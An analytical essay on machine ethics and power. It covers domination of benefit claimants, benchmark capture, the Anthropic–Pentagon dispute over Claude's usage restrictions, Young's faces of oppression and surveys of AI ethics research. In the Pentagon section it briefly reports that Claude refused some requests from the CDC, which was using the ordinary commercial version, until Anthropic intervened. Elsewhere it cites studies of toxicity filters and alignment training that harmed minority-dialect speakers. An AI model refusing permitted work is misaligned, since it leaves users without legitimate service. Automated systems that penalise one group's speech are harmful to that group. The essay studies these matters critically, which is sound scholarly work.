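Principles about power can apply on very different scales. A rule against helping anyone seize illegitimate control of a country concerns rare and catastrophic events. The landlord in the rent strike has seized nothing. He may have bought the building lawfully, and the law may allow him to offer monthly leases. A model could follow the rule about seizures perfectly and still see the case as forty people breaking a contract. To cover everyday domination, a document would also need to address lawful power. It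 could include, for instance, a principle that a model should notice when one party can interfere at will in another's basic choices, and should not mistake the weaker party's silence for consent. One test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents is whether any of their passages on power would apply to this landlord.

Broad principles, such as avoiding harm or treating people fairly, might protect a marginalised person without mentioning power, depending on how the model interprets them. *Governing AI through character*, a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, calls it "moral compression" when a developer reduces many people's conflicting moral views to a short principle or a score. Training requires some compression of this kind, but the compression also determines which disagreements can still affect the model. For example, a tenants' union might count an insecure lease as a harm in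 itself, while a landlords' association might count only an eviction. The instruction to avoid harm hides that dispute, and later choices about examples and ratings settle it without making it visible.

Lazar would reply that no list of rules can anticipate every situation, so a model has to interpret its principles however they are worded. This is a good reason to want competent models, but the wording may still matter. Researchers could measure how much it matters by adapting the experiment with publicly drafted principles. They would train two models identically, except that only one model's principles would mention lawful but unchecked power, and then give both models the rent strike case with secure leases and with insecure ones.

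## Who controls an automated moral judgement

The control objection would still apply to a model that passed every such test. Suppose the benefits office buys a model that recognises unchecked power perfectly and never suspends payments unfairly. The company that made it could release a version with different principles next month, and the office could switch off the step that sends difficult cases to a hearing. Claimants would get good verdicts only as long as both organisations chose to provide them.

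### Formal ethics and moral understanding

One version of the objection concerns moral progress and targets formal ethics. Formal ethics includes the machine ethics methods described so far and the use of symbolic logic to check moral arguments, which the philosopher Harry Gensler proposed in 1996. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Moral progress requires people to understand why acts are right or wrong.
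2. People gain this understanding by taking part in inclusive moral deliberation.
3. Differences in power already distort that deliberation.
4. Formal systems make the distortion worse, because they favour people who command the formalism or decide on its use.
5. Formal ethics therefore tends to hold back moral progress.

The first premise relies on the philosopher Alison Hills's distinction between knowing *that* an act is wrong and knowing *why*. An official who understands why payments shouldn't be suspended without a hearing can see that evicting a tenant without one is also wrong, while an official who has merely been told the rule about payments may not. But if a court forced the office to hold hearings, claimants would be better off even if no official understood the reason for them. The argument doesn't count this as progress because it uses Michele Moody-Adams's account, in which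 deeper understanding is part of what progress means. A weaker premise, that improvements nobody understands are fragile, is easier to defend, since officials will abandon the hearings once the court stops monitoring them.

The second premise draws on Jürgen Habermas's ideal of discussion, in which everyone affected takes part and has an equal chance to contribute. Participants can empathise with one another, argue openly rather than strategically, and are swayed only by the better argument. Critics fear that machines will replace this practice. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed an artificial moral adviser that would gather facts and tell users what their own moral standards require. Someone who just obeys it may learn little about ethics. But an adviser designed to ask what an absent neighbour would say might give its user more practice than she would otherwise get. The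 argument includes no evidence comparing people who use such tools with people who don't.

The critics base their third premise on Michel Foucault's view that power is always present in human relationships, because people try to direct one another's behaviour. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a company that used improperly obtained data on Facebook users to target political advertising. Researchers doubt that the advertising changed many votes, but the premise hardly depends on this example, since Beth's talks with her employer about dismissals illustrate the same point. The premise also weakens the case against machines, because if power distorts ordinary debate, a formal system should be compared with that distorted debate rather than with Habermas's ideal. For example, a shy claimant might do better under a published rule than at a meeting run by managers.

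The fourth premise combines the advantage of understanding a formalism with the advantage of being educated. A claimant who cannot follow a calculation of expected choiceworthiness will struggle to challenge its credences. But educated speakers dominate debates in ordinary language too, and somebody can usually translate a formula into a sentence such as "your payments stop before anyone hears you". Language models have lowered the barrier of formalism further, since their written principles and their users' questions are in ordinary language.

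The power to decide on a system's use is harder to dismiss. The critics cite Tesla, which can change how more than a million cars drive, almost at once, by sending them new software whose details are a trade secret. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that delaying the release of its Autopilot system for fear of bad press or legal liability would be "morally reprehensible". He may have been right that an early release would save lives, but he was also deciding what risks every pedestrian near a Tesla should bear in the meantime.

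However, Tesla's power came from its control of the software, not from a formal theory of ethics. The example therefore supports an objection to private control more than an objection to formalisation. The argument's conclusion is accordingly moderate, and allows formal methods that help people deliberate or that carry out a consensus people have reached through inclusive debate and can still challenge.

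### Control as domination

The neo-republican critique, which is based on Pettit's theory of freedom and unrelated to the American party, addresses control directly. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas 2025) separates the "shapers" of an AI system, who develop and deploy it, from the "affected", who use it or live with its results. On a liberal view that equates freedom with non-interference, the affected lose freedom only when the shapers actually interfere. For Maas, as for Pettit, they lose it if the shapers merely have uncontrolled power over them. Maas cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of the largest technology companies to a loaded gun on a table, where the wrong person could pick it up.

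Maas gives three reasons why such power arises. The shapers make the important decisions, AI systems are so opaque that it is hard to hold anyone accountable, and the surrounding social structures strengthen the shapers and make it harder for the people affected to challenge them. In the benefits office, managers and their supplier choose the rule for suspending payments. The claimant cannot find out why the model flagged her, and she cannot take her claim to a rival office or afford a lawyer.

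This is why Maas thinks more explainable systems are not enough. With a perfect explanation of the model's decision, the claimant would know why she had lost her income but might still have nobody to appeal to. Voluntary consultation has a similar weakness, because the office can ignore the advice. Maas proposes "design for non-domination", which would cover the legal and economic setting as well as the software.

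The theory could apply too broadly, since almost every software company can change its product without asking its users. Maas concentrates on core sectors such as healthcare and public administration, which fits Pettit's focus on basic liberties. Even there, courts, regulators and competitors may already limit what the shapers can do. Whether a particular system dominates people therefore depends on facts about those limits, which nobody can learn by examining only the model.

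### From the moral machine to its owners

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025) rejects the individual moral agent, whether a person or a machine, as the starting point for the ethics of AI. Mühlhoff regards an AI system as an arrangement of software, companies, users and workers, and wants ethicists to ask who profits from it, who gains power and whose objections go unheard. On this view, the actors that need aligning are mostly corporations, and democratic regulation is the way to align them.

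Mühlhoff argues that an individualist outlook hides patterns. In his example, someone denies that there is a gender pay gap on the grounds that there are only individual women, each paid a competitive wage. A machine that assessed each wage separately could make the same mistake. Mühlhoff also criticises researchers who find and correct biases in AI systems without asking what the systems are for. He thinks they provide the industry with a free repair service.

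Under his method, ethicists should first examine how power and commercial interests shaped the usual ideas about a technology, including their own, and only then judge it and propose rules. This order would help with the benefits office, because an ethicist who began by asking how accurately the software detects undeclared income would have accepted the office's description of the problem. Asking first why the office had bought the software might reveal that the government wanted to cut spending and had never looked for people who were receiving too little.

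But regulating companies still requires decisions about how machines should behave. A regulator who wants to protect claimants has to specify whether the software may suspend payments before a hearing, and what evidence it needs. Machine ethicists try to answer these questions, so regulation does not replace their work. Correcting bias can also matter. In the hospital case, a better measure of need would have directed more help to Black patients. Mühlhoff is also optimistic about governments. He wants ethicists to help the state control imbalances of power, but this offers less guidance when the state itself is the powerful party.

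### Who defines a good score

Companies and universities also influence automated moral judgement by deciding how to test it. *The Benchmark Trap*, by Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft, describes how this works for AI benchmarks in general. Once a benchmark is widely used, a high score brings citations, trust and customers, so developers adjust their models to raise the score. Rich laboratories have an advantage because computing is expensive. Elite institutions also create many of the most popular benchmarks, so those who build the systems have a large say in what counts as a good one.

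An AI company can have a direct conflict of interest in a benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The company and the benchmark's creator, Epoch AI, kept the arrangement secret until the model's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Many benchmarks are also poorly defined. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

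Their closest example to a moral benchmark is RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test for toxic language that relies on a single automated tool, Perspective API, to decide which remarks are toxic. Researchers came to treat the tool's scores as a standard despite its known biases. If the tool mistook a minority's ordinary speech for abuse, developers who trained for a better score would teach their models to avoid that speech.

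Moral benchmarks could acquire the same kind of authority. The ETHICS dataset, for example, supplied part of Delphi's training data and was later used in separate tests of language models' fairness and resistance to pressure. One group's labels thus influenced several studies, but this shows only that researchers reuse convenient data. Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that a wealthy laboratory has captured a moral benchmark, and they leave domination, which Young understands as exclusion from decision-making, for other work. Their proposed remedy would still suit moral tests. They want regulators to set up places where different groups can repeatedly examine a system in its actual setting and contest the results. In the benefits office, claimants could then object that a test rewarded the model for detecting fraud but did not count wrongly suspended payments.

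### Human officials and inspectable rules

Defenders of machine ethics can reply that human officials dominate people too. A caseworker who dislikes a claimant can lose her form, interpret a rule harshly or invent a reason afterwards. Software can be easier to examine, because an inspector can resubmit a case with only the claimant's marital status changed and see whether the decision changes. The same test would not work on a caseworker, who would remember the first case.

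Automation also means that a single error or correction can affect more decisions. Suppose 100 officials each decide 1,000 claims a year, and ten of them are prejudiced against single mothers. Their prejudice can affect up to 10,000 claims. If the office replaces all 100 officials with a program that has learned the same prejudice, the program decides all 100,000 claims, and no claimant has a chance of getting an unprejudiced official. But correcting the program once would fix all future decisions, whereas the office might never identify the ten prejudiced officials.

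This reply refutes the claim that automation always increases domination. It doesn't show that any particular system reduces domination, because the advantages depend on access. Outsiders can't submit the test cases if the supplier keeps the program secret, and whatever an inspector discovers will change nothing if the office can ignore it.

Stephen Cave and colleagues reached a similarly mixed judgement about the whole field in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019). They found good initial reasons for pursuing it, since it might improve the moral conduct of people and machines. They also warned that moral machines could fail or be turned to bad ends, marginalise alternative value systems, and weaken people's moral agency. The danger to alternative values grows as more institutions use the same system. For example, a claimant whom one office misjudges may face the same model at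 the housing department and the bank.

### What contestation requires

Talat and colleagues worry that nobody is accountable for a machine's verdict. This becomes a practical problem when someone tries to challenge a verdict. A right to "human review" may achieve little on its own. The table shows what the woman whose payments stopped would need, and how the office could appear to provide a remedy without giving her one.

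| What she needs | How the remedy could fail |
|---|---|
| To know that software influenced the decision | The letter says only that the office has reviewed her case |
| The facts and the rule behind it | The office sends a general description of the software |
| A chance to dispute both | She can correct her income but cannot object to suspension before a hearing |
| A reviewer outside the office who can overrule it | The reviewer reports to the same manager and trusts the same score |
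| An income while she waits | The appeal takes six months and she loses her home after two |
| Protection from reprisals | The model treats her complaint as a sign of fraud |

A claimant who wins an appeal may get her money back while the rule stays unchanged, so the software goes on making the same mistake about other claimants. If most people who appeal win, the office should look for the common mistake and reopen the cases of people who did not appeal, since they may have lacked the time or confidence. Claimants' organisations should also be able to challenge the rule itself.

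These protections cost money and slow decisions down. An office could reasonably use a lighter process for a late reminder letter than for a suspended income.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) shows how hard it is to tell who has unchecked power. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

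On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency production powers to force it to provide the models without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

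Both sides complained about unchecked power. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the government's position gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

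The company's veto was weak in practice because its restrictions were only contractual. It could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the models. But a developer also influences a system through training. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic helped to resolve the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models.

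The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The court stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but it could not punish the company so broadly for its views. In Pettit's terms, the threatened designation was interference because it attached a penalty to one of the company's options.

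On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

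The litigation shows what challenging a decision can achieve. The California court made the government defend itself using its own records, which contained a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to models already in use. But these challenges took months and required expensive lawyers. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, describing the potential harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A benefits claimant would have far fewer resources, and the harm to her would be harder to contain.

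### Company, state or public?

The people the restrictions were meant to protect were not parties to the negotiations. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by the radio station WFMD said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On Pettit's account, a lack of interest does not protect people, because officials can change their minds, but a law that courts enforce can. Anthropic objected that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

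The company's restrictions have the same weakness, because Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of them and could later drop the other two. The department could also buy from competitors, which Hegseth said had never raised such concerns. Americans who relied on Anthropic to prevent surveillance would therefore depend on one company's goodwill and on its rivals following its example. People in other countries would have even less protection, since the surveillance ban covered only Americans.

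The two restrictions also raise different questions. Anthropic said that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A developer is well placed to judge the reliability of its own system, although independent testers should check that judgement. Whether a government may use AI to watch its own citizens is a political question, and technical knowledge gives a company no special authority to settle it. A company can still refuse to take part, and letting the government punish such refusals would remove one of the few outside checks on it.

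The public has the best claim to set limits on surveillance, through legislation that binds every agency and supplier. Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but the department should not decide alone how far it may watch the people it serves. Legislation is slow, and a majority might permit surveillance that falls mainly on an unpopular minority, so courts would still need to protect basic rights. People also cannot contest surveillance they don't know about, so an independent inspector with security clearance would have to examine how agencies used the models. The inspector would need the power to stop an unlawful use and to notify the people affected when secrecy was no longer necessary.

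## Which harms are left out

Machine ethics systems usually receive a short text about one agent and one act, but many serious injustices don't take that form. Inspectors and courts are limited in a similar way, because they can correct a harm only if somebody reports it or looks for it.

Iris Marion Young's list of five "faces" of oppression helps show what this format misses. In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014, reprinting work from 1990), Young began with the groups that American social movements called oppressed, including women, Black people, old people and disabled people. She doubted that any single definition fitted them all, so she described oppression as a family of five conditions. Any one of them is enough to make a group oppressed, and none is more basic than the others (Critical Legal Thinking, *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression*, 2023). Young adds that an oppressed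 group need not have an oppressor, although some other group always benefits.

### The five faces

Exploitation is the steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to another. Young took the idea from Marx but extended it to women's unreciprocated care for men, and to the menial jobs that American employers tended to fill with Black and Latino workers. Suppose a delivery company's software learns which riders accept low fees and offers those riders less. Every rider agrees to every fee, but if the riders who can't afford to refuse are mostly recent migrants, their work steadily enriches the company at their expense.

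For Young, marginalisation happens to "people the system of labor cannot or will not use". Hiring software that marks down gaps in a CV could marginalise carers and people with chronic illnesses, if enough employers bought it. Young thought that money alone would not put this right. People who live on benefits have to submit to officials' often arbitrary authority, and even marginalised people who live comfortably may feel bored and useless. On Young's account, the woman whose payments the benefits office suspended was in a weak position before the software made any mistake.

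Powerless people take orders and rarely give them. They have little chance to use their judgement or develop skills, and other people don't treat them with respect. A warehouse worker who follows headset instructions on which shelf to visit next, and how quickly, is powerless in this sense, even though no single instruction is objectionable.

Under cultural imperialism, a dominant group treats its own experience and culture as the norm. Other groups become conspicuous, because people see them through stereotypes, and also invisible, because nobody considers their point of view. Moral safeguards can have this effect too, as when a toxicity filter imposes one group's manners on another. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cite several studies of toxicity filters and one of alignment training which found that these measures harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American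 English.

Violence is systemic, in Young's sense, when attackers choose victims for their membership of a group. The oppression includes members' knowledge that they could be attacked, even if they never have been. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane et al., 2022) describes a computer system that the Kansas City police began using in the 1960s to help decide where to send officers. It used the race of people arrested and crime figures for each area, and led to heavier policing of Black residents. Surveillance increases the number of encounters that can turn violent, even though it isn't violence in itself.

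| Face | What a system would need to know | Does a short text about one act contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Who gains from the work, who does it, and what else they could do | Seldom; it shows an offer and an acceptance |
| Marginalisation | What happened to the same people at many employers over several years | No; it shows one rejection |
| Powerlessness | Who sets the rules and who can question them | Sometimes; one sentence can state it |
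| Cultural imperialism | Error rates for each group, and whose habits the designers took as standard | No, and the training labels may share the bias |
| Violence | How often members of the group suffer attacks, and why | Partly; it can show one attack and its motive |

Machine ethics handles violence and powerlessness best, because a short text can describe an attack or identify who gives the orders. The other three faces require comparisons between groups, so it matters what counts as a group. Young distinguishes social groups from "aggregates", sets of people who merely share an attribute such as eye colour. She thinks Black Americans are a group more because of their common history, status and sense of identity than because of their skin colour. A database column headed "race" records only an aggregate, though researchers needed data on race to discover the hospital algorithm's bias.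 Such data can show that a group fares worse, but not why, or what the treatment means to its members.

### Discounted testimony

Young's list deals less directly with testimonial injustice, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker described in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a hearer believes a speaker less than she deserves because of a prejudice about people like her. Suppose the claimant tells the benefits office that its database has confused her with her sister. The caseworker doubts her, though he would have believed a retired headmaster who said the same thing, and writes in the file, "Claimant disputes the record but offers no evidence." A machine that judges the case from this file starts with a description in which the caseworker has already discounted her word.

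To detect the injustice, the machine would need evidence of how the caseworker treats equally well-supported statements from other people, which a few hundred files might contain but a single file can't. Testing is easier when the machine is the hearer, because a tester can keep the statement the same and change only the speaker. The experiments on pronouns and storytelling described earlier used roughly this method, but they measured verdicts about fairness and blame, not whether the model treated a speaker as credible.

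Error rates can also understate harms of this kind. *Est-ce que vous compute?* (2021) discusses people who speak in a way that a language system handles poorly. They can switch to the dominant way of speaking, which is tiring and reinforces the norm that excludes them, or they can speak as they normally do and get worse service. When someone switches successfully, no error is recorded, so a system could seem to work equally well for everybody because some users do extra work. *Est-ce que vous compute?* concludes that such problems "won't give way to technological solutions", since they come from the structure of an unjust world. That seems too strong as a claim about the system itself, because software that understood both ways of speaking would remove this choice, although the same people would still face it at a job interview.

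### Small harms that add up

In Sandy's story, different people's acceptable acts add up to an injustice. Small differences can also add up within a single process. Suppose an employer uses software at four stages of hiring. At each stage, 50% of most applicants pass, but only 45% of equally qualified applicants from one minority do. After four stages, 6.25% of the majority applicants are hired and 4.1% of the minority applicants are, so the minority gets about a third fewer jobs than it would at the majority's pass rate. A tester would need about 1,600 applicants from each group to detect the gap at one stage by the usual statistical standards. A small employer might never have that many, and could honestly report that it had found no evidence of discrimination. A description of one application wouldn't reveal the harm either, though pooled records from many employers could.

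Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, describe another harm that involves no decision about any individual. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people. Developers of medical AI need money and digital records, so they tend to work on conditions that already have both. A patient with sickle cell anaemia may suffer because nobody built the tool that would have helped her, and a machine that judges how doctors use existing tools will never evaluate her case.

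### Harms in making the machine

Other people are harmed before the machine receives its first case, among them the annotators who label the data it learns from. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that they often face low and unstable pay, isolation, and physical and psychological distress. It also cites research which found that strict instructions and close supervision make annotators' labels more likely to reflect the client's views than their own. Bottom-up machine ethics bases its claim to legitimacy on learning from many people's judgements. If the annotators are exploited and powerless in Young's sense, it may instead be learning the opinions of the company that pays them.

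Mining the metals for the hardware causes further harm. Sharma (2025) applies McKeown's categories to the whole supply chain in a master's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*. Sharma classes the harms of mineral extraction as avoidable structural injustice, because years of reporting on mines have made them foreseeable. Sharma classes the exploitation of workers as deliberate, because powerful companies maintain it for profit. Sharma concludes that the large technology companies at the end of the chain are morally responsible, because they have the most power to change it.

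The argument about responsibility is stronger than the distinction between the two kinds of injustice. A company that profits from low pay may have designed the arrangement or merely failed to end it, and only evidence about its decisions could show which. It is also hard to say how much of the harm from mining to attribute to machine ethics, because the same metals go into phones and cars. Annotation is more closely connected to machine ethics, since a project that needs more human moral judgements usually has to pay for more annotation.

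A language model can easily explain what is wrong with practices such as paying people too little to label disturbing material. But designers rarely ask a system about its own production, and by the time it can answer, the annotators have finished their work. Its answer could still affect how the company builds its next system.

### What researchers write about

The best-known evidence of what researchers overlook is Birhane and colleagues' survey of AI ethics as a whole, which doesn't separate out machine ethics papers. The team collected all 535 papers from the first four years (2018 to 2021) of the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, and analysed 526 of them. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing discussion, and two people independently coded 91% of the papers.

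The coders first decided whether a paper was concrete or abstract. A concrete paper dealt with an existing technology, a particular group or people's actual experience, while an abstract one relied on things like universal principles, thought experiments or mathematics. They then rated how the paper treated unequal effects. "Strong" papers made these effects their main subject, "medium" papers discussed them substantially, and "weak" papers mentioned them in passing. "Agnostic" papers mentioned no effects on people, and "inadequate" ones handled the subject naively or harmfully. Finally, for strong, medium and weak papers, the coders recorded whether the paper named the groups affected.

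| Share of papers | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 41% | 59% |
| Strong or medium on unequal effects | 12% | 37% |
| Agnostic | 61% | 29% |

Over the four years, 40% of papers were agnostic and 31% were weak. Of the strong papers, 89% named the affected groups, but most weak papers did not. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field's attention to marginalised groups remained shallow. Their figures also show that the field was changing quickly.

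The coders applied the scheme consistently, with agreement scores above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the scheme itself includes contestable judgements. For example, they rated one paper on affirmative action in college admissions as inadequate because its model left out past injustice, a limitation its authors had acknowledged. Birhane and colleagues think leaving out that history defeats the purpose of studying affirmative action, but others might accept a limited model if its limits are stated openly.

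The survey's case study also shows that papers can name a group without examining its situation. COMPAS is a program that estimates whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk disproportionately often. Many later papers used ProPublica's data to test fairer prediction methods. Birhane and colleagues object that most of these papers never addressed why the police and courts treat Black communities as more criminal, or whether better prediction would help the people concerned. They mention two partial exceptions: a study of bias in the arrest records themselves and an auditing toolkit developed with community organisers.

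This is a guess, but machine ethics might do worse on this scheme, which would class a typical trolley paper as abstract and perhaps agnostic. The survey is also becoming dated. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that the two conferences had published 1,775 papers by July 2025, so Birhane and colleagues' sample covers less than a third of the total.

Silva and Oduro's survey is much larger and more recent. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. They identified 4,226 papers on AI ethics, of which 1,778 mainly concerned fairness and discrimination. Only 70 focused on people's ability to contest decisions, 58 on labour and data work, and 42 on the Global South or decolonial perspectives. Of 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, 137 referred only to "racial or ethnic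 minorities", and 77 named Black or African-diaspora communities.

These figures don't show whether the improvement that Birhane and colleagues found has continued, because the two surveys measured different things. An abstract can also omit a group that the paper discusses at length. But the distribution of topics fits a smaller review by Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*. They examined 91 empirical papers and found that the research concentrated heavily on technical bias detection, which reduced Blackness to measurable variables and neglected structural conditions. Researchers can therefore study a marginalised group with methods that miss much of the oppression it faces.

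### Why the same harms go missing

Abeba Birhane, lead author of the 2022 survey, traces the problem to an assumption about people. In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), she argues that Western science inherited from Descartes and Newton a habit of reducing messy, changing things to a fixed essence. Her alternative, relational ethics, starts from people's relationships and the experience of those whom technology harms most. She puts understanding before prediction and denies that bias is simply inaccuracy, since accurate data can record an unjust society.

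Suppose the benefits office's model correctly predicts that single mothers' claims contain more errors than other people's. A designer interested only in prediction would flag their claims for investigation. Someone following Birhane's approach would ask why the errors occur, and might discover that the form makes no sense to a parent whose working hours change every week. The office could then rewrite the form. Birhane also holds that machine learning changes the society it describes. Here, repeated investigations might discourage eligible mothers from applying.

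This explains why a field that treats people as separate individuals with fixed properties would keep overlooking the relations between them. Birhane goes further, arguing that complex human behaviour cannot be predicted precisely, even in principle. If she is right, the office should not trust forecasts of who will commit fraud. But a machine can identify an employer's unchecked power over a worker without predicting what either will do, so her argument doesn't establish the representation objection.

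A decolonial critique traces the problem to the history of the categories that researchers use. *Decolonial AI* (2020) uses "algorithmic oppression" for the way automated systems extend one group's unjust subordination and another's privilege. It argues that researchers can use decolonial theory to connect examples from different countries to their history, and to look beyond North American and European ideas of identity and harm. For instance, a fairness test built around American racial categories would not detect caste discrimination in India. A system could pass the test in one country and then be sold in another where the test misses the main form of oppression.

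*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) reports that some writers object to the comparison with colonialism because historical colonialism involved brutal physical violence and data extraction does not. It also describes Dan McQuillan's view that governments commit "administrative violence" when they hand decisions and surveillance over to AI. A border system that wrongly turns back a refugee can lead to physical harm, but that is still quite different from conquest. The point about categories is valuable whether or not the word "colonial" fits.

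A simpler explanation is that researchers have little incentive to look further. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) observes that scholars in the field tend to be technology enthusiasts, seldom argue for prohibition, and criticise particular applications more than the society around them. There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations. But between 2018 and 2021 researchers came to write more often about people whom AI had harmed, without abandoning Western philosophy, which suggests that the omissions aren't inevitable.

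### Robot rights and human harms

Some critics think that speculation about machines also distracts from what is happening to people. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued that robots are human artefacts and not the kind of thing that could have rights. They also argued that the debate takes attention away from urgent problems such as biased machines, exploited labour and lost privacy. Robot rights concern what people owe to machines, whereas machine ethics concerns how machines should behave, so a successful argument against robot rights would not automatically count against machine ethics.

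In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) tried to measure the imbalance. They compared publications on robot rights and the moral status of machines with publications on reducing algorithmic bias, and counted the grants and policy documents linked to each.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
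| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |

Per publication, research on bias had about three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents as research on hypothetical harms to machines. Yet scholars write about as much on these hypothetical harms as on documented harms to people, a mismatch that Karthikeyan and Boudourides call a blind spot. They acknowledge that the data do not show one subject displacing the other.

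The figures make displacement look less likely, at least in funding and policy, where human harms get much more attention than moral status. The definition of a blind spot is also odd, because it counts stronger support for research on bias as part of the evidence of a problem. Better evidence of displacement would be a funder moving money from bias to robot rights, or work on bias declining as work on moral status grew.

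Silva and Oduro's data show little sign of such a decline. Between 2020 and 2025, ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers at the ten conferences, even as safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4%. Only one of the 69,290 papers had the welfare of AI systems as its main safety topic. But the survey excluded journals, where philosophers publish much of their work on robot rights, and research on human harms might have grown faster without the competition. Paper counts also don't measure what journalists and politicians discuss. Robot rights may have displaced attention to human harms in public debate, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened in research.

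### Choice of scope and limits of method

Machine ethicists can reply that most of these harms were never their subject. They set out to govern how a machine behaves, and nobody expects a robot that reminds people to take their pills to identify inequality in the health service. Human professions divide the work the same way. A nurse can treat her patients well without knowing who mined the metal in her thermometer, and other people are responsible for investigating that.

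This is a good defence for the pill robot, and for mining in general. It is weaker where the machine's own conduct causes the harm. If a benefits program wrongs a few more single mothers than other claimants each week, the total is something the program has done. The founders of the field also looked beyond single acts. Moor could see the benefit of Qatar's robot jockeys only by considering more than one camel race.

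The defence also depends on someone else examining the wider harms. A care home that buys a robot with a certificate of ethical behaviour may assume that an expert has checked everything that matters. If the certificate covers only how the robot talks to residents, its issuer should make that clear, and the home should still ask whether the robot will replace the only staff member who has time to listen to them.

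An omission can be a choice of scope or a limit of the method, depending on what designers would have to change to include the harm. To include annotators' pay, they would only have to ask the system a different question and supply the facts. To include the gap in hiring, they would need a different kind of input, because a program that processes one application at a time will not detect the gap whatever principles it follows. To correct a filter that wrongly flags a dialect as abuse, they would need judgements from people who speak the dialect, and a rule that gives those judgements priority when the majority disagrees.
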